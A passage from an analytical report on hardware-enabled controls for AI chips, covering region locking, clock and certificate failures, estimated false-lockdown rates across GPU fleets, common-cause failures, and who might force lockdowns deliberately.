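IAPS considers consequences that vary greatly in severity. A regulator could use missing or odd reports to decide where to send investigators. It could reduce a chip's ability to exchange data with other chips until the owner explained the problem. Or it could use "region locking", which disables a chip completely if nobody can verify its location. Under region locking, a missing reply has the same effect as a missing licence, and anyone who can block the connection for long enough can lock the chip.

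More recent work tends to recommend investigation. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a central system of delay measurements, with physical inspections to follow up the leads it produces. CSET concludes that such a system would help enforce export controls but has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar's 2026 report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also from IAPS, similarly treats delay checks as a first step in detection. An anomaly would lead to a video or on-site inspection, and the authorities would act only if they confirmed a violation.

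An inspection can reveal innocent reasons for a chip's silence that the chip itself can't detect. Avellar notes that delay checks offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has installed them. An owner's spare accelerators would be silent for months, and all of them would be in violation if silence alone counted as one.

But inspectors are scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar, and the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem. If a chip stayed locked until an inspector visited, an outage of a few hours could lock it for weeks. Letting the chip work during the investigation would avoid that loss, but it could also give a real smuggler weeks with a working chip.

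CSET also recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. A central operator could more easily tell faults from smuggling. If thousands of chips in several countries stopped replying within the same minute, the operator would have good reason to suspect its own equipment. But if those chips were region-locked, a failure of the central servers could disable all of them. IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmarks could cover the world, with one serving a whole city or subregion in parts of Asia and eastern Europe. Losing even one landmark could therefore leave no way to verify the location of many chips that had not been smuggled.

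Nvidia's location service does not yet raise this problem, because its software only reports. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says that the company made the service compulsory for some overseas cloud providers in November 2026 without giving a start date or explaining what would happen to an operator that declined. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes, like Huizenga's version, only avoids requiring them, so a manufacturer could still add region locking.

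A chip that locked down over missed location checks would need a grace period, as it does for missed licences. Petrie's allowance could provide one by counting operations. A grace period in hours or days would be easier for owners to plan around, but as IAPS points out, the chip would need a reliable way to tell how long ago it last verified its location.

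## Clocks and expiry dates

An expiry date is useful only if the chip can reliably determine the date. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among flexHEG's requirements because some guarantees depend on time. A developer might promise to stay under a computing limit until a treaty ends, or a regulator might issue an operating licence that expires on 31 March. In either case, a wrong clock could lock a compliant owner's chip.

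### Three sources of time

A chip can keep time by counting the ticks of an internal oscillator, or it can get the time from a server over a network or from navigation satellite signals.

An oscillator, usually a quartz crystal, needs nothing from outside the device, so it is hard to interfere with from a distance. But its rate is never exactly right. An error of 20 parts per million makes the clock gain or lose about 52 seconds in 30 days and about 10.5 minutes in a year. At that rate it would take 137 years to gain a full day, so drift alone would almost never lock a chip whose owner renews the licence a day early. Drift matters more for very short deadlines. With the ten-minute updates that Davidad suggests, an uncorrected clock would be off by ten minutes after 347 days.

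An oscillator measures only elapsed time, so someone has to set the date once, and a battery usually has to keep the clock running while the device is off. In the Luna USB HSM 7, the battery powers only the clock. Thales expects it to outlast the device, and if it fails, the owner sets the time again and the keys are unaffected. A governed accelerator could not safely let its owner set the time, because the owner could choose an earlier date and make an expired licence valid again. A chip that lost the date might therefore stay locked until the manufacturer or regulator restored the date.

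Most computers correct their clocks over the internet using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A few servers get the time from atomic clocks or satellites and pass it to other servers, which pass it on again, so an error in one of the first servers can spread to many computers. Schmidt (2004), in *Reflections on Ten Years of Network Time Service*, reports that the US Naval Observatory's three servers in Washington handled more than 5,000 packets a second from millions of clients in the United States and 63 other countries.

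A site that used satellite time would probably put a receiver on the roof and send the time to the chips by cable. The chips would then depend on the receiver and every machine in between.

### Forward and backward errors

Suppose a licence expires at time *E* and the chip's clock is ahead of the true time by *e*. The chip stops when its clock reads *E*, which happens at the true time

*E* − *e*

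A clock that is five months fast immediately ends every licence with less than five months left, so a saboteur would want a fast clock. If the clock is slow, *e* is negative and the chip keeps running after its licence should have ended, which would help an owner who wants to cheat.

Under some rules, a slow clock can also lock a chip. A digital certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular party, has a start date as well as an end date. If the chip's clock is far enough behind, a new certificate appears not yet valid.

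| Rule | Clock jumps forward | Clock jumps back |
|---|---|---|
| Licence ends on a date | Chip locks early | Chip runs too long |
| Certificate starts on a date | Chip accepts it early | Chip rejects it until the clock catches up |
| Chip must pass a check every 30 days | Chip locks if the jump exceeds the time left | Chip runs too long, but may lock when the clock is right again |

The last entry may seem odd, but many computers had a problem of this kind in 2012.

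### The Naval Observatory error

On 19 November 2012, the Naval Observatory's time servers gave the year as 2000 for 52 minutes, according to Microsoft's recovery guide *Fixing When Your Domain Traveled Back In Time* (Morowczynski, 2012). *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set* (Bambenek, 2012) traced the error to a server that somehow went back to 2000 after a reboot. A measurement in *Year 2000?*, a discussion on the time-nuts mailing list, put two of the servers 378,691,200 seconds behind. That is exactly 12 calendar years, so they had the right day and time of day but the wrong year.

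The error also reached computers that did not use the observatory directly. Rao (2012), a network operator, reported that the clocks on several Windows servers had jumped to the year 2000, even though the servers got their time from Microsoft and NIST, the US standards institute. The jump broke many things, including user authentication.

Some problems continued after the clocks were corrected. Many organisations manage their user accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory, in which servers called domain controllers copy changes from one another. By default, a controller will not copy from a partner if it last did so more than 60 or 180 days ago, because the partner may still hold records that others have deleted. Controllers that copied successfully during the error recorded the date as November 2000. Once their clocks were right, they appeared to have gone 12 years without copying, so the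 safeguard blocked further copying. In Morowczynski's instructions, administrators check for outdated records and then lift the block by hand.

A governed accelerator that had to verify its location every 30 days could lock in the same way. If it passed a check while its clock read 2000, it would seem 12 years overdue as soon as someone corrected the clock. It could avoid this by counting the oscillator's ticks since the last check instead of comparing dates.

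Newer Windows domain controllers had some protection because they ignored any time more than 48 hours from their own. One contributor to the time-nuts discussion had a server that compared enough sources to work out the correct time. Comparing sources helps only if they are independent. Rao's two sources had different operators, but his servers still took the wrong date.

Morowczynski warns that a limit on clock changes may also stop a computer from returning to the correct time, and that it gives no protection if the computer picks up a wrong time during a reboot. Under a 48-hour limit, a spare accelerator stored for six months with a dead clock battery would reject the correct date. Over ten years, Microsoft's support staff had seen customers' clocks jump by days to decades, which was one reason the company left the limit off for ordinary machines in a domain. Raymond (2016), on a Microsoft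 developers' blog, says standalone Windows computers had a 15-hour limit by default.

### A repair feature that moved clocks forward

Microsoft added Secure Time Seeding to Windows 10 in 2015, mainly to help computers whose clock batteries had died. According to Microsoft's *Secure Time Seeding*, the feature estimates the time from data a computer receives while making secure connections, including server timestamps and the validity periods of certificate checks. If confidence in the estimate is high enough, Windows uses it to correct a badly wrong clock, then fetches a more precise time by NTP.

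Secure Time Seeding sometimes appears to have set correct clocks to the wrong time. Kaspersky's *Wrong system time and insecure Secure Time Seeding* gives OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, as the main suspected cause, because it puts random values where Windows expects a server's current time. The problem could also affect Windows Server 2016, 2019 and 2022. Kaspersky quotes a senior Microsoft support official who unofficially advised administrators to turn the feature off on domain controllers.

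In a comment on Microsoft Tech Community, one administrator described a domain controller whose clock jumped five months ahead for seven minutes, even though it was also using Microsoft's time server. Logins failed and a production database recorded the wrong dates. This is one person's account, and the administrator inferred the cause from press coverage, but it shows how much damage a short forward error can do. The same error would have immediately locked a governed accelerator with a 30-day licence, which would have recovered after seven minutes only if it accepted the corrected time.

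### When time may never run backwards

A designer may not want the chip to accept such a correction, because turning a clock back is the obvious way to prolong an expired permission. In an old support article, Microsoft told Windows 2000 administrators not to try something similar by moving a domain controller's clock to "extend the useful life of a system backup".

A governed accelerator could prevent this by storing the latest time it has accepted and rejecting anything earlier. But if it once accepted a time in the future, it would reject the correct time until the real date caught up. That would take five months after the five-month jump. After a 12-year jump, the undamaged chip would be out of service for longer than any accelerator remains useful.

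The licensor could issue a licence that expires after the clock's false date, but if someone then corrected the clock, the chip would be licensed to run for years. A safer repair would be an authorised reset, in which the licensor signs a message containing the correct time and, as in Petrie's licences, a fresh random number from the chip. The key that signs these messages would need as much protection as the licensing keys, since anyone who held it could turn back the clock on any chip.

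A better defense would be to keep the chip from storing the false time. While the chip is on, its oscillator should drift from an outside time source by no more than about a minute a month. If a server's reported time jumps ahead five months in a day, the chip can ignore it and raise a warning. This check fails only when the chip has been off and its clock has stopped, so the riskiest moment is a restart after the battery has died.

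### The access an attacker would need

Anyone who controls equipment between the chip and the time server can change unsigned network time messages without touching the chip or accessing the owner's computers. Signing the messages prevents this. As Raymond points out, controllers in a Windows domain sign their time messages, so an attacker who could forge one would already have a far more valuable key. A signature doesn't help if the server itself has the wrong time, as in 2012.

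An attacker could also delay a signed message. To estimate the current time, a computer normally takes the time in the server's reply and adds *R*/2, where *R* is the round-trip time. The clock ends up fast by *R*/2 if the whole delay was on the way to the server, or slow by *R*/2 if it was on the way back. If a chip discarded any reply that arrived more than ten seconds after its request, delays could never make its clock wrong by more than five seconds. The attacker could still block every message, but the chip's oscillator would keep adequate time for months, and an operating licence would probably expire before the clock drifted too far.

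An attacker would need a transmitter within range of the receiver's antenna to fake satellite signals, but no access to the building or its network. One false signal could give the wrong time to every chip that relied on the receiver. The oscillator check would protect chips that were already running, but a chip that had just restarted without a working clock would have nothing to compare the signal with.

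A guarantee processor with no clock of its own would have to get the time from the server it is installed in. The server's owner, or an intruder with administrator access, could then falsify it. Secure enclaves have the same problem when they rely on the host's operating system for the time, because encrypting an enclave's memory doesn't prevent the host from supplying a false time. The guarantee processor therefore needs at least an oscillator inside the secure enclosure.

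### Certificates that expire on time

A chip with an accurate clock can still lock if a certificate expires before anyone replaces it. On 7 December 2014, several thousand payment terminals in American shops went blank. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that some merchants suspected hackers. Equinox Payments, which owned the Hypercom terminal brand, said that a cryptographic certificate in the devices had expired.

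A larger failure began in Germany on 24 May 2022, when Verifone's H5000 terminals stopped accepting cards. The affected terminals could not take card payments for more than a week (Benkelberg, 2022). According to The Local (2022), the H5000 was one of the three most widely used models in German retail, and estimates put the number of affected shops in the thousands. Aldi Süd, Lidl, Rewe and Penny used other models and were unaffected.

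The cause remains disputed. Hackaday's *Expired Certificate Causes German Payment Meltdown* attributed the failure to an expired security certificate stored on the terminals. The payment company Unzer also blamed a "certificate error". The Local reported that Verifone denied a certificate had expired and called the problem a software fault. The Hypercom failure is therefore better evidence that expiry can stop a fleet of devices.

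The German case is more useful for judging recovery. Unzer told merchants that nobody could fix the terminals remotely and that each needed manual repair or replacement. cards Karten cartes' *Telecash tauscht Terminals vom Typ H5000 aus* (2022) reported that one provider, Telecash, had already distributed several thousand replacement terminals of other models. By contrast, an expired certificate took the podcast platform Megaphone offline for eight hours on 31 May 2022, according to BornCity's *Outage due to expired certificate (2022/05/31/)* (2022). A company can replace a certificate on its own servers much faster than it can replace one inside thousands of devices in other people's buildings.

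If 100,000 accelerators shared a certificate and their clocks had drifted for a year by up to 20 parts per million in either direction, they would all lock within about 21 minutes of each other when it expired. Better clocks would not spread the lockdowns out. Giving each batch a different expiry date would at least make the first failures a warning for the rest. Petrie similarly suggests separate licensing keys for each batch, to limit the damage from a theft.

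A chip also needs a way to accept a new certificate after the old one has expired. If it checks updates using the expired certificate, it will reject the update that would repair it, and technicians may have to visit every site.

### A date condition in a Polish train

A device can also stop working because of a date in its software that the owner doesn't know about. In 2022, the Polish workshop SPS hired three security researchers, two of them from the group Dragon Sector, to find out why trains built by Newag would not start after maintenance. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) describes their findings.

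One train stopped on 21 November 2022 although it was not in a workshop. Its computer reported that the compressor had failed, but the mechanics found nothing wrong with it. The researchers found code that reported this failure if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021.

The train was due for maintenance in November 2021. It went in a little early and returned to service in January 2022. A correct comparison of whole dates would have stopped it as soon as it returned, but the software compared the day, month and year separately, and the condition was false because the month was 1. The condition held only from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December, a total of 21 days a year. Someone testing the train on any of the other 344 days would have seen no fault.

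The researchers analysed the software of 29 trains and found that 24 had functions missing from the official instructions. Some trains were set to lock after spending at least ten days at particular workshops, which the software identified by satellite position. Another was set to fail after a million kilometres. If the researchers are right, these were forced lockdowns that the manufacturer had built in.

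Newag denies programming its trains to lock. In March 2026, Spider's Web reported that Newag was suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk (*Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła*). Its claims include copyright infringement and unfair competition.

For governed accelerators, the case supports flexHEG's requirement that outsiders can audit the system for hidden controls. The auditors would have to read the software or run it through many simulated dates, because an ordinary test covers only the day it is run. As with the false compressor report, an accelerator could also report a cooling fault when a lockdown had another cause, which could keep its owner's engineers busy for weeks.

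### Doing without dates

Petrie's operating licences avoid most of these problems because they are limited by a count of operations and tied to a fresh random number. They have no end date, so a false clock jump, forward or backward, can't end or prolong them. The chip doesn't keep a date that would be lost when a battery dies, and its built-in licensing keys don't depend on a certificate that expires.

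Some of Petrie's designs still measure short periods. One alternative block waits a second between attempts, so guessing a licence would take about a year. An oscillator is enough, since the block only has to time one second.

The licensor can handle many calendar rules for the chip. If a permission ends on 31 March, the licensor issues no more licences after that date. This cutoff is less exact, because chips can still use whatever allowance they have left. An idle chip uses none, so an owner could keep a fleet switched on but idle and save a full day's work for long after the permission ended. The chip could prevent this by cancelling any allowance more than, say, three days old, which would require it to measure three days but not to know the date.

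Numbered messages can also replace some dates. Petrie and Aarne describe Rollback Protection, which lets a device run only firmware whose version number is higher than a stored value. A governed accelerator could treat new rules the same way and reject old ones without a clock. It would still need a timer to detect that someone was withholding newer rules. If the authorities mistakenly issued a message with the highest possible number, the chip would reject every later one, just as a clock that never runs backwards rejects the correct time after wrongly jumping ahead.

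A calendar is hardest to avoid at a site that receives its rules by one-way broadcast, where a chip can't request a licence. If a rule takes effect on a treaty's start date or limits computing per calendar year, the chip has to apply the date itself. It also needs the date for records that an inspector will later compare with events elsewhere. A wrong date in a record doesn't have to stop the chip, though. The chip could mark the entry as doubtful, keep working and leave the inspector to find out what happened to the clock.

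## How often a fleet would lock falsely

A governed accelerator could lock falsely in several ways. If each is rare, the chip's overall rate of false lockdown is close to the sum of the separate rates. For example, a chip with a 0.02% yearly chance of locking because of its battery and a 0.03% chance of locking because of a memory error has a combined chance of about 0.05%. Figures for these rates are hard to find because nobody is known to have run a fleet of such chips, and HSM manufacturers do not appear to publish how often their products respond when no tampering has occurred.

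A false-alarm rate for one product might not help much in estimating another's. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* says that opening the panel that holds the cooling fans registers as tampering on one Thales appliance. Entrust's *Physical Security* says that replacing the fan tray or a power supply does not trigger tamper detection on the nShield Connect, a competing HSM, and neither does vibration. An owner who replaced worn fans would get a false alarm each time on the first device and none on the second. Repair records for payment terminals would cover many more devices, but terminals get knocked far more often.

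### Building the estimate

Studies of GPU clusters give rough starting points for two of the triggers, temperature and memory errors.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training a language model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to a GPU's temperature sensor or to its thermal interface, the material that carries heat out of the chip. That is about 0.25% per GPU-year (one GPU running for a year). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs and attributes only three of 678 interruptions to these causes or to system cooling. If each server held eight GPUs, the rate was about 0.05% per GPU-year. Many of these faults would probably never push a chip to a tamper limit, because a hot chip slows down first.

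For memory, the best figures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted 32 uncorrectable double-bit errors on 848 GPUs over 855 days, or 1.6 errors per 100 GPU-years. But most of the errors occurred during testing, on six GPUs. A chip can lock permanently only once, so a check that disabled each GPU at its first double-bit error would have disabled roughly six, or 0.3% of the GPUs a year.

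The other inputs are assumptions. If staff replace each battery every five years and mishandle one in a thousand, the yearly rate of false lockdown from battery changes is 0.02%. Training causes a power swing every five seconds, or about 6.3 million a year. A glitch detector that triggered falsely on one swing in a billion would lock 0.6% of chips a year. No comparable figure exists for enclosure sensors, so their range is the widest.

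| Trigger | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0 | 0.02% | 0.2% | Assumed: no battery, or staff mishandle one in 1,000 or one in 100 |
| Enclosure sensors | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1% | Assumed |
| Temperature | 0.0005% | 0.025% | 0.25% | Meta's rates, assuming 1%, 10% or all of the faults reach the limit |
| Voltage | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 0.6% | Assumed: one false alarm per trillion, 100 billion or billion swings |
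| Memory checks | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | Delta's rate, assuming 1%, 10% or all of the affected chips lock |
| Total per chip per year | 0.005% | 0.1% | 2.4% | |

The middle total is no more reliable than the guesses behind it, and the high total is almost 500 times the low one.

The table leaves out clocks, certificates and operating licences because faults in these usually lock many chips together. Licence lockouts would also far outnumber all the others. In the earlier example with occasional long outages, a site whose chips had 24 hours of work left would lock 0.06 times a year, a yearly rate of 6% for every chip there. A single total would hide the fact that those chips would start again when the connection returned, whereas a designer might make any of the triggers in the table disable a chip permanently.

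### Comparison with ordinary failures

If 0.1% of chips locked falsely each year, a fleet of 100,000 would have 100 false lockdowns a year, or about two a week. A training job on 16,384 chips that stopped whenever one of them locked would stop about every 22 days. At the low rate it would stop about every 15 months, and at the high rate about once a day.

Large training jobs already stop much more often than every 22 days. Meta's 419 interruptions came about three hours apart, a rate of 0.17 per GPU-year, and false lockdowns at the middle rate would have added less than 1% to the total. Meta's figures are for H100s and are more than two years old, but newer studies report broadly similar rates.

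Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on their 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 much older V100s.

| Cluster | Events counted | Rate per GPU-year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 H100s | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 0.17 |
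| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 0.10, with eight GPUs per server |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 17 failures in 55 days | 0.22 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 V100s | 58 incidents in a year | 0.45 |

The rows count different things, and small clusters have more non-GPU equipment per GPU that can fail, so the table can't show which GPU is the most reliable. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 0.29 per GPU-year, but their rate in the table implies one about every 50 minutes. Even so, the lowest rate in the table is about 100 times the middle estimate for false lockdowns and four times the high one.

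Failures also tend to come from a few bad machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. False lockdowns would probably cluster too, in chips with poor sensors or racks with poor cooling. If the lockdowns were temporary, an operator could notice the pattern and repair the equipment.

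### The cost of a permanent lockdown

After an ordinary failure, software usually replaces the faulty machine with a spare and restarts the job from its last saved copy. The Llama 3 training needed significant manual intervention only three times. Of the 58 incidents in *DumpsterCluster*, eight required new hardware, and only one of those involved a GPU. A permanent false lockdown, by contrast, always requires a new accelerator.

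The size of the job determines how much worse a permanent lock is than a restart. If a chip locks permanently with two years of useful life left, the owner loses about 17,500 hours of its work, in addition to the interruption.

The median downtime in Lablup's cluster was 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when people retried it manually. For a job on 480 GPUs, 1.9 hours is about 900 GPU-hours, so losing a chip would be a loss almost 20 times as large as the interruption. Meta kept its Llama 3 cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time despite 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Each interruption therefore took up at most about 17 minutes on average, or 4,600 GPU-hours across the cluster, and losing a chip would be a loss about four times as large.

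Salpekar and colleagues report that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes if every GPU has to stop. A ten-minute stop loses almost 17,000 GPU-hours, about as much computing time as losing the chip itself. A temporary false lockdown in such a job would therefore lose about half as much computing time as a permanent one, even if the chip recovered at once. The training method that Salpekar and colleagues propose reduces the stall to three minutes by letting most of the GPUs continue while one group recovers.

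These figures exclude the wait for a replacement. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a cluster of newly introduced accelerators, found that the time to repair a server depended mainly on when an outside company could service the accelerator. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

Operators keep spare capacity to cover GPU failures. Three of Lablup's 63 servers were spares, and Cui and colleagues estimate that a larger system would need 5–20% extra capacity. A fleet of 100,000 chips with 5% in reserve has 5,000 spares, which could easily cover 100 scattered lockdowns a year.

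Operators can also reverse the removal of an ordinary machine. When ByteDance can't quickly find the cause of a failure, it deliberately removes more machines than are likely to be faulty, because searching for the exact fault could leave thousands of GPUs idle (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). It can test a healthy machine and return it to work, but it could not do the same with an accelerator that had permanently disabled itself.

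### Why most lockdowns would be false alarms

Suppose the fleet has 100 false lockdowns and one real attack a year, and the sensors always detect the attack. Then only one of the 101 lockdowns, or about 1%, is genuine. Most lockdowns are false because attacks are rare, and the sensors may still be very good, since 99.9% of unattacked chips get through the year without locking.

About 17% of lockdowns would be genuine at the estimate's low rate of false lockdowns, and about 0.04% at its high rate. For half to be genuine, false lockdowns would have to fall to one a year across the whole fleet, or 0.001% per chip per year.

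ByteDance has run into the same problem when predicting GPU faults. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several prediction methods on data from a ByteDance cluster. One method caught every case of a certain memory fault but also raised alerts on 121 healthy cases, so only 4.7% of its alerts were right. Two-thirds of the alerts from the researchers' own system, Falcon, were right, but it caught only a third of the faults. When they put Falcon into service for another type of fault, they tuned it mainly to avoid false alerts, because each one meant moving work to other machines, running tests and sending someone to inspect the GPU. In service, 80% of its alerts were right.

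An inspector could use further evidence to distinguish attacks from false alarms. If a certain kind of damage to the enclosure were 100 times as likely after an attack as after a false alarm, finding it would raise the probability that an attack caused the lockdown from 1% to about 50%. A second, independent clue that was ten times as likely after an attack would raise it to about 91%.

The sensors can be useful even if only a small share of alarms are genuine. A government might accept losing 100 chips a year to stop one serious treaty violation. But if each locked chip had a different owner, a regulator that treated every lockdown as proof of tampering would wrongly accuse about 100 owners for each one it caught tampering.

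A lockdown is also more likely to be genuine if an attacker targets many chips at once. If an owner triggered 1,000 lockdowns by trying to open accelerators in a year with 100 false lockdowns, about 91% of that year's lockdowns would be genuine. A sudden cluster of lockdowns would therefore look suspicious, but ordinary faults can cause clusters too.

### Chips that lock together

The calculations so far assume that each chip locks independently. If instead a single event locked 20,000 chips once every 200 years on average, and no chips locked at other times, the fleet would still average 100 lockdowns a year.

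With 100 scattered lockdowns a year, a day with five or more would occur about once in 270 years, so the worst day in two centuries would probably involve four or five chips. In the other case, the worst day would lock a fifth of the fleet. The 5,000 spares would replace only a quarter of those chips, and a manufacturer might take months to supply the rest.

The second fleet would usually look safer. Over five years it would have a 97.5% chance of no false lockdowns, while the first would have about 500. An operator who judged the two by their records would almost certainly choose the second fleet, even though it is the one exposed to the disaster.

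Engineers call this kind of event a common-cause failure. The simplest way to model it is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a common cause makes every component in a group fail together (PTC's *Beta Factor Model*). If each chip locks falsely at a total rate λ, and a share β of that rate comes from common causes, then

scattered rate per chip = (1 − β) × λ

rate of shared events per group = β × λ

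A fleet of *N* chips in groups of *m* has *N*/*m* groups, so it would have β × λ × *N*/*m* shared events a year, each locking *m* chips.

At the middle rate of 0.1%, and assuming β is 10%, the fleet of 100,000 would have 90 scattered lockdowns a year, and shared events would lock another ten chips a year on average. If each shared event locked a whole rack of 72 chips, the fleet would have one about every seven years, compared with about one in 2,000 years if each locked a whole building of 20,000.

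The second figure is hard to believe, given how often power and cooling fail. The model makes shared events rare whenever scattered ones are rare, but the two often have different causes. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, and GPU errors caused none of them. One followed power fluctuations from a tornado and three came from network problems. These four, about 1.7 a year, involved the kinds of fault that could set off a voltage sensor or interrupt a licence. If one in 100 such events locked every chip at a site, each chip would have a 1.7% yearly rate of false lockdown from shared events alone. If the yearly rate from scattered events were 0.1%, β would be about 94%.

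Estimating shared events directly from outage records is therefore better than guessing a value for β. Sun and colleagues found that about 13% of the maintenance tickets in ByteDance's cluster concerned the building or its environment. Using that figure as β would be a mistake, because a ticket doesn't show how many GPUs failed together.

The model's assumption that the whole group fails is also crude. On Delta, 14% of the 2,987 errors in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, affected two or more GPUs, but only 35 errors affected all eight in a server. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, covers the beta factor and two other models, which can represent events that disable only part of a group.

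The nuclear industry has studied common-cause failures for decades because a power plant's backup pumps and generators might all fail together. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) sorts the causes into components, design, environment, human action and a remainder. A fleet of accelerators has counterparts to these, such as a bad batch of batteries, identical voltage limits, a heatwave or a certificate that nobody renewed. The 2024 disconnections in Virginia combined design and environment, since data centres with the same settings were exposed to the same grid fault.

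However, the nuclear data would be a poor source for β. Ma and colleagues note that some analysts doubt the method of scaling results from small groups of components to larger ones, and a fleet of accelerators is far larger than any set of backup pumps. The number of recorded events also fell so much between 1980 and 1997 that updates since 2009 have left out the earlier years. If accelerators followed the same trend, the first governed chips would have more shared failures than later ones.

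### Which inputs matter most

These estimates combine the scattered rates with an event that locks 20,000 chips once in 2,000 years (low), 200 years (middle) or 20 years (high). The fleet of 100,000 would lose an average of 15 chips a year with every input at its low value, 200 with the middle values and about 3,400 with the high values. The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time.

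| Change to the middle case | Average chips locked a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Staff mishandle ten times as many batteries | 380 |
| Every heat-related fault reaches the tamper limit | 430 |
| Every GPU with a double-bit error locks | 470 |
| Voltage detectors misread one swing in a billion | 800 |
| The shared event comes once in 20 years | 1,100 |
| Enclosure sensors have a 1% false rate | 1,200 |
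| Any chip's false alarm locks its whole rack of 72 | 7,300 |

The last row has the largest effect, even with equally reliable sensors. It could arise if a design combined two of Petrie and Aarne's options, a rack-sized enclosure and sensors that each trigger the response alone. Each of the 100 scattered false alarms a year would then lock 72 chips. Using one set of sensors for the whole rack, with the same 0.1% rate as a single chip, would bring the average back to 200, but the lockdowns would come in batches of 72, about 1.4 times a year.

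A trial could narrow the range for scattered lockdowns fairly cheaply. If a trial has no false lockdowns, the true annual rate per chip is probably below three divided by the number of chip-years tested, with 95% confidence. If a thousand chips ran for three years without a false lockdown, the rate would probably be below 0.1% a year.

The same trial would provide very little evidence about shared events. If all the chips were in one building, the trial would cover only three building-years, enough to rule out events that happen more than about once a year. Showing that a building-wide lockdown happens less than once in 200 years would take 600 building-years without one, however many chips each building held.

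## Who could force a lockdown, and what it would gain them

A trial can measure how often chips lock by accident, but not how often someone will lock them on purpose, which depends on who can reach a trigger and what they would gain. A cloud tenant might want to extort money from the provider or stop a competitor's work. A hostile state might want to halt a rival's AI development during a crisis. Even the chips' owner might want false alarms to hide a real violation.

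### What attackers have demonstrated

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a forced lockdown on a tamper-responsive accelerator. The table lists the closest evidence for each trigger.

| Trigger | Who could force it | Reach | What ends the lockdown | Has anyone demonstrated it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory check | Tenant | One machine per attack | Power cycle | Yes, on a desktop with Intel SGX |
| Failure counter | Anyone who can submit wrong values | One chip | Waiting or a reset | It is documented behaviour in TPMs |
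| Real heat | Tenant or insider | A rack or a building | Cooling, unless the response is permanent | Partly: programs heated a CPU server, which did not lock |
| False temperature reading | Outsider with a nearby transmitter | Sensors within range | Same as for real heat | Partly: on an infant incubator, which did not lock |
| Voltage | Insider, or someone who can disturb the grid | A site or a region | Depends on the response | No, but an accidental grid fault moved data centres to backup power |
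| Licence or location check | Outsider who can block a connection, or the licensor | A site, or every licensed chip | A renewal or a passed check | No |
| Clock | Outsider who controls a time source | Every chip using that source | Correct time or an authorised reset | No, but an accidental error disrupted Windows servers in 2012 |
| Enclosure or battery | Insider | One enclosure at a time | Often nothing | IBM's 4769 has a built-in erase feature |
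| Hidden condition in firmware | Supplier | Every device with that firmware | New firmware | Researchers say they found this in Polish trains, which the manufacturer denies |

A tenant needs only an ordinary account, but can usually reach only the machines the provider assigns. On a governed accelerator, the tenant might be able to trigger a lockdown by breaking a rule, without a memory attack. If the chip locks when it detects a forbidden training run, a tenant could start one under a false name and leave the provider with a locked chip. Badly specified rules can also lead a chip to misclassify a workload, and Petrie and Aarne list them as something developers might exploit to evade limits. A saboteur could instead lock the chip by running permitted work that it misclassifies as forbidden.

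An outsider who blocks a site's connection can lock every chip there without entering the building, and one who disables the licensor's servers can lock every customer's chips. The second attack would suit extortion. If the chips could work for only three more days, the licensor would have that long to restore service or pay.

The type of check also affects how precisely an attacker can choose a victim. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that under region locking, whoever owns the landmark servers can decide where chips work but can't single out particular devices. An attacker who took over those servers would have to lock a whole area, perhaps including chips belonging to its allies. An attacker who controlled licences issued to individual devices could stop one company and leave its neighbours running.

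### Compromised suppliers and hostile states

A supplier can add a backdoor for forcing a lockdown before the owner receives the hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might try to add backdoors to flexHEG to sabotage accelerators. A backdoor could cause an obvious disruption when triggered by a signal or timer, or it could introduce unpredictable errors, much as the Stuxnet operation secretly sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

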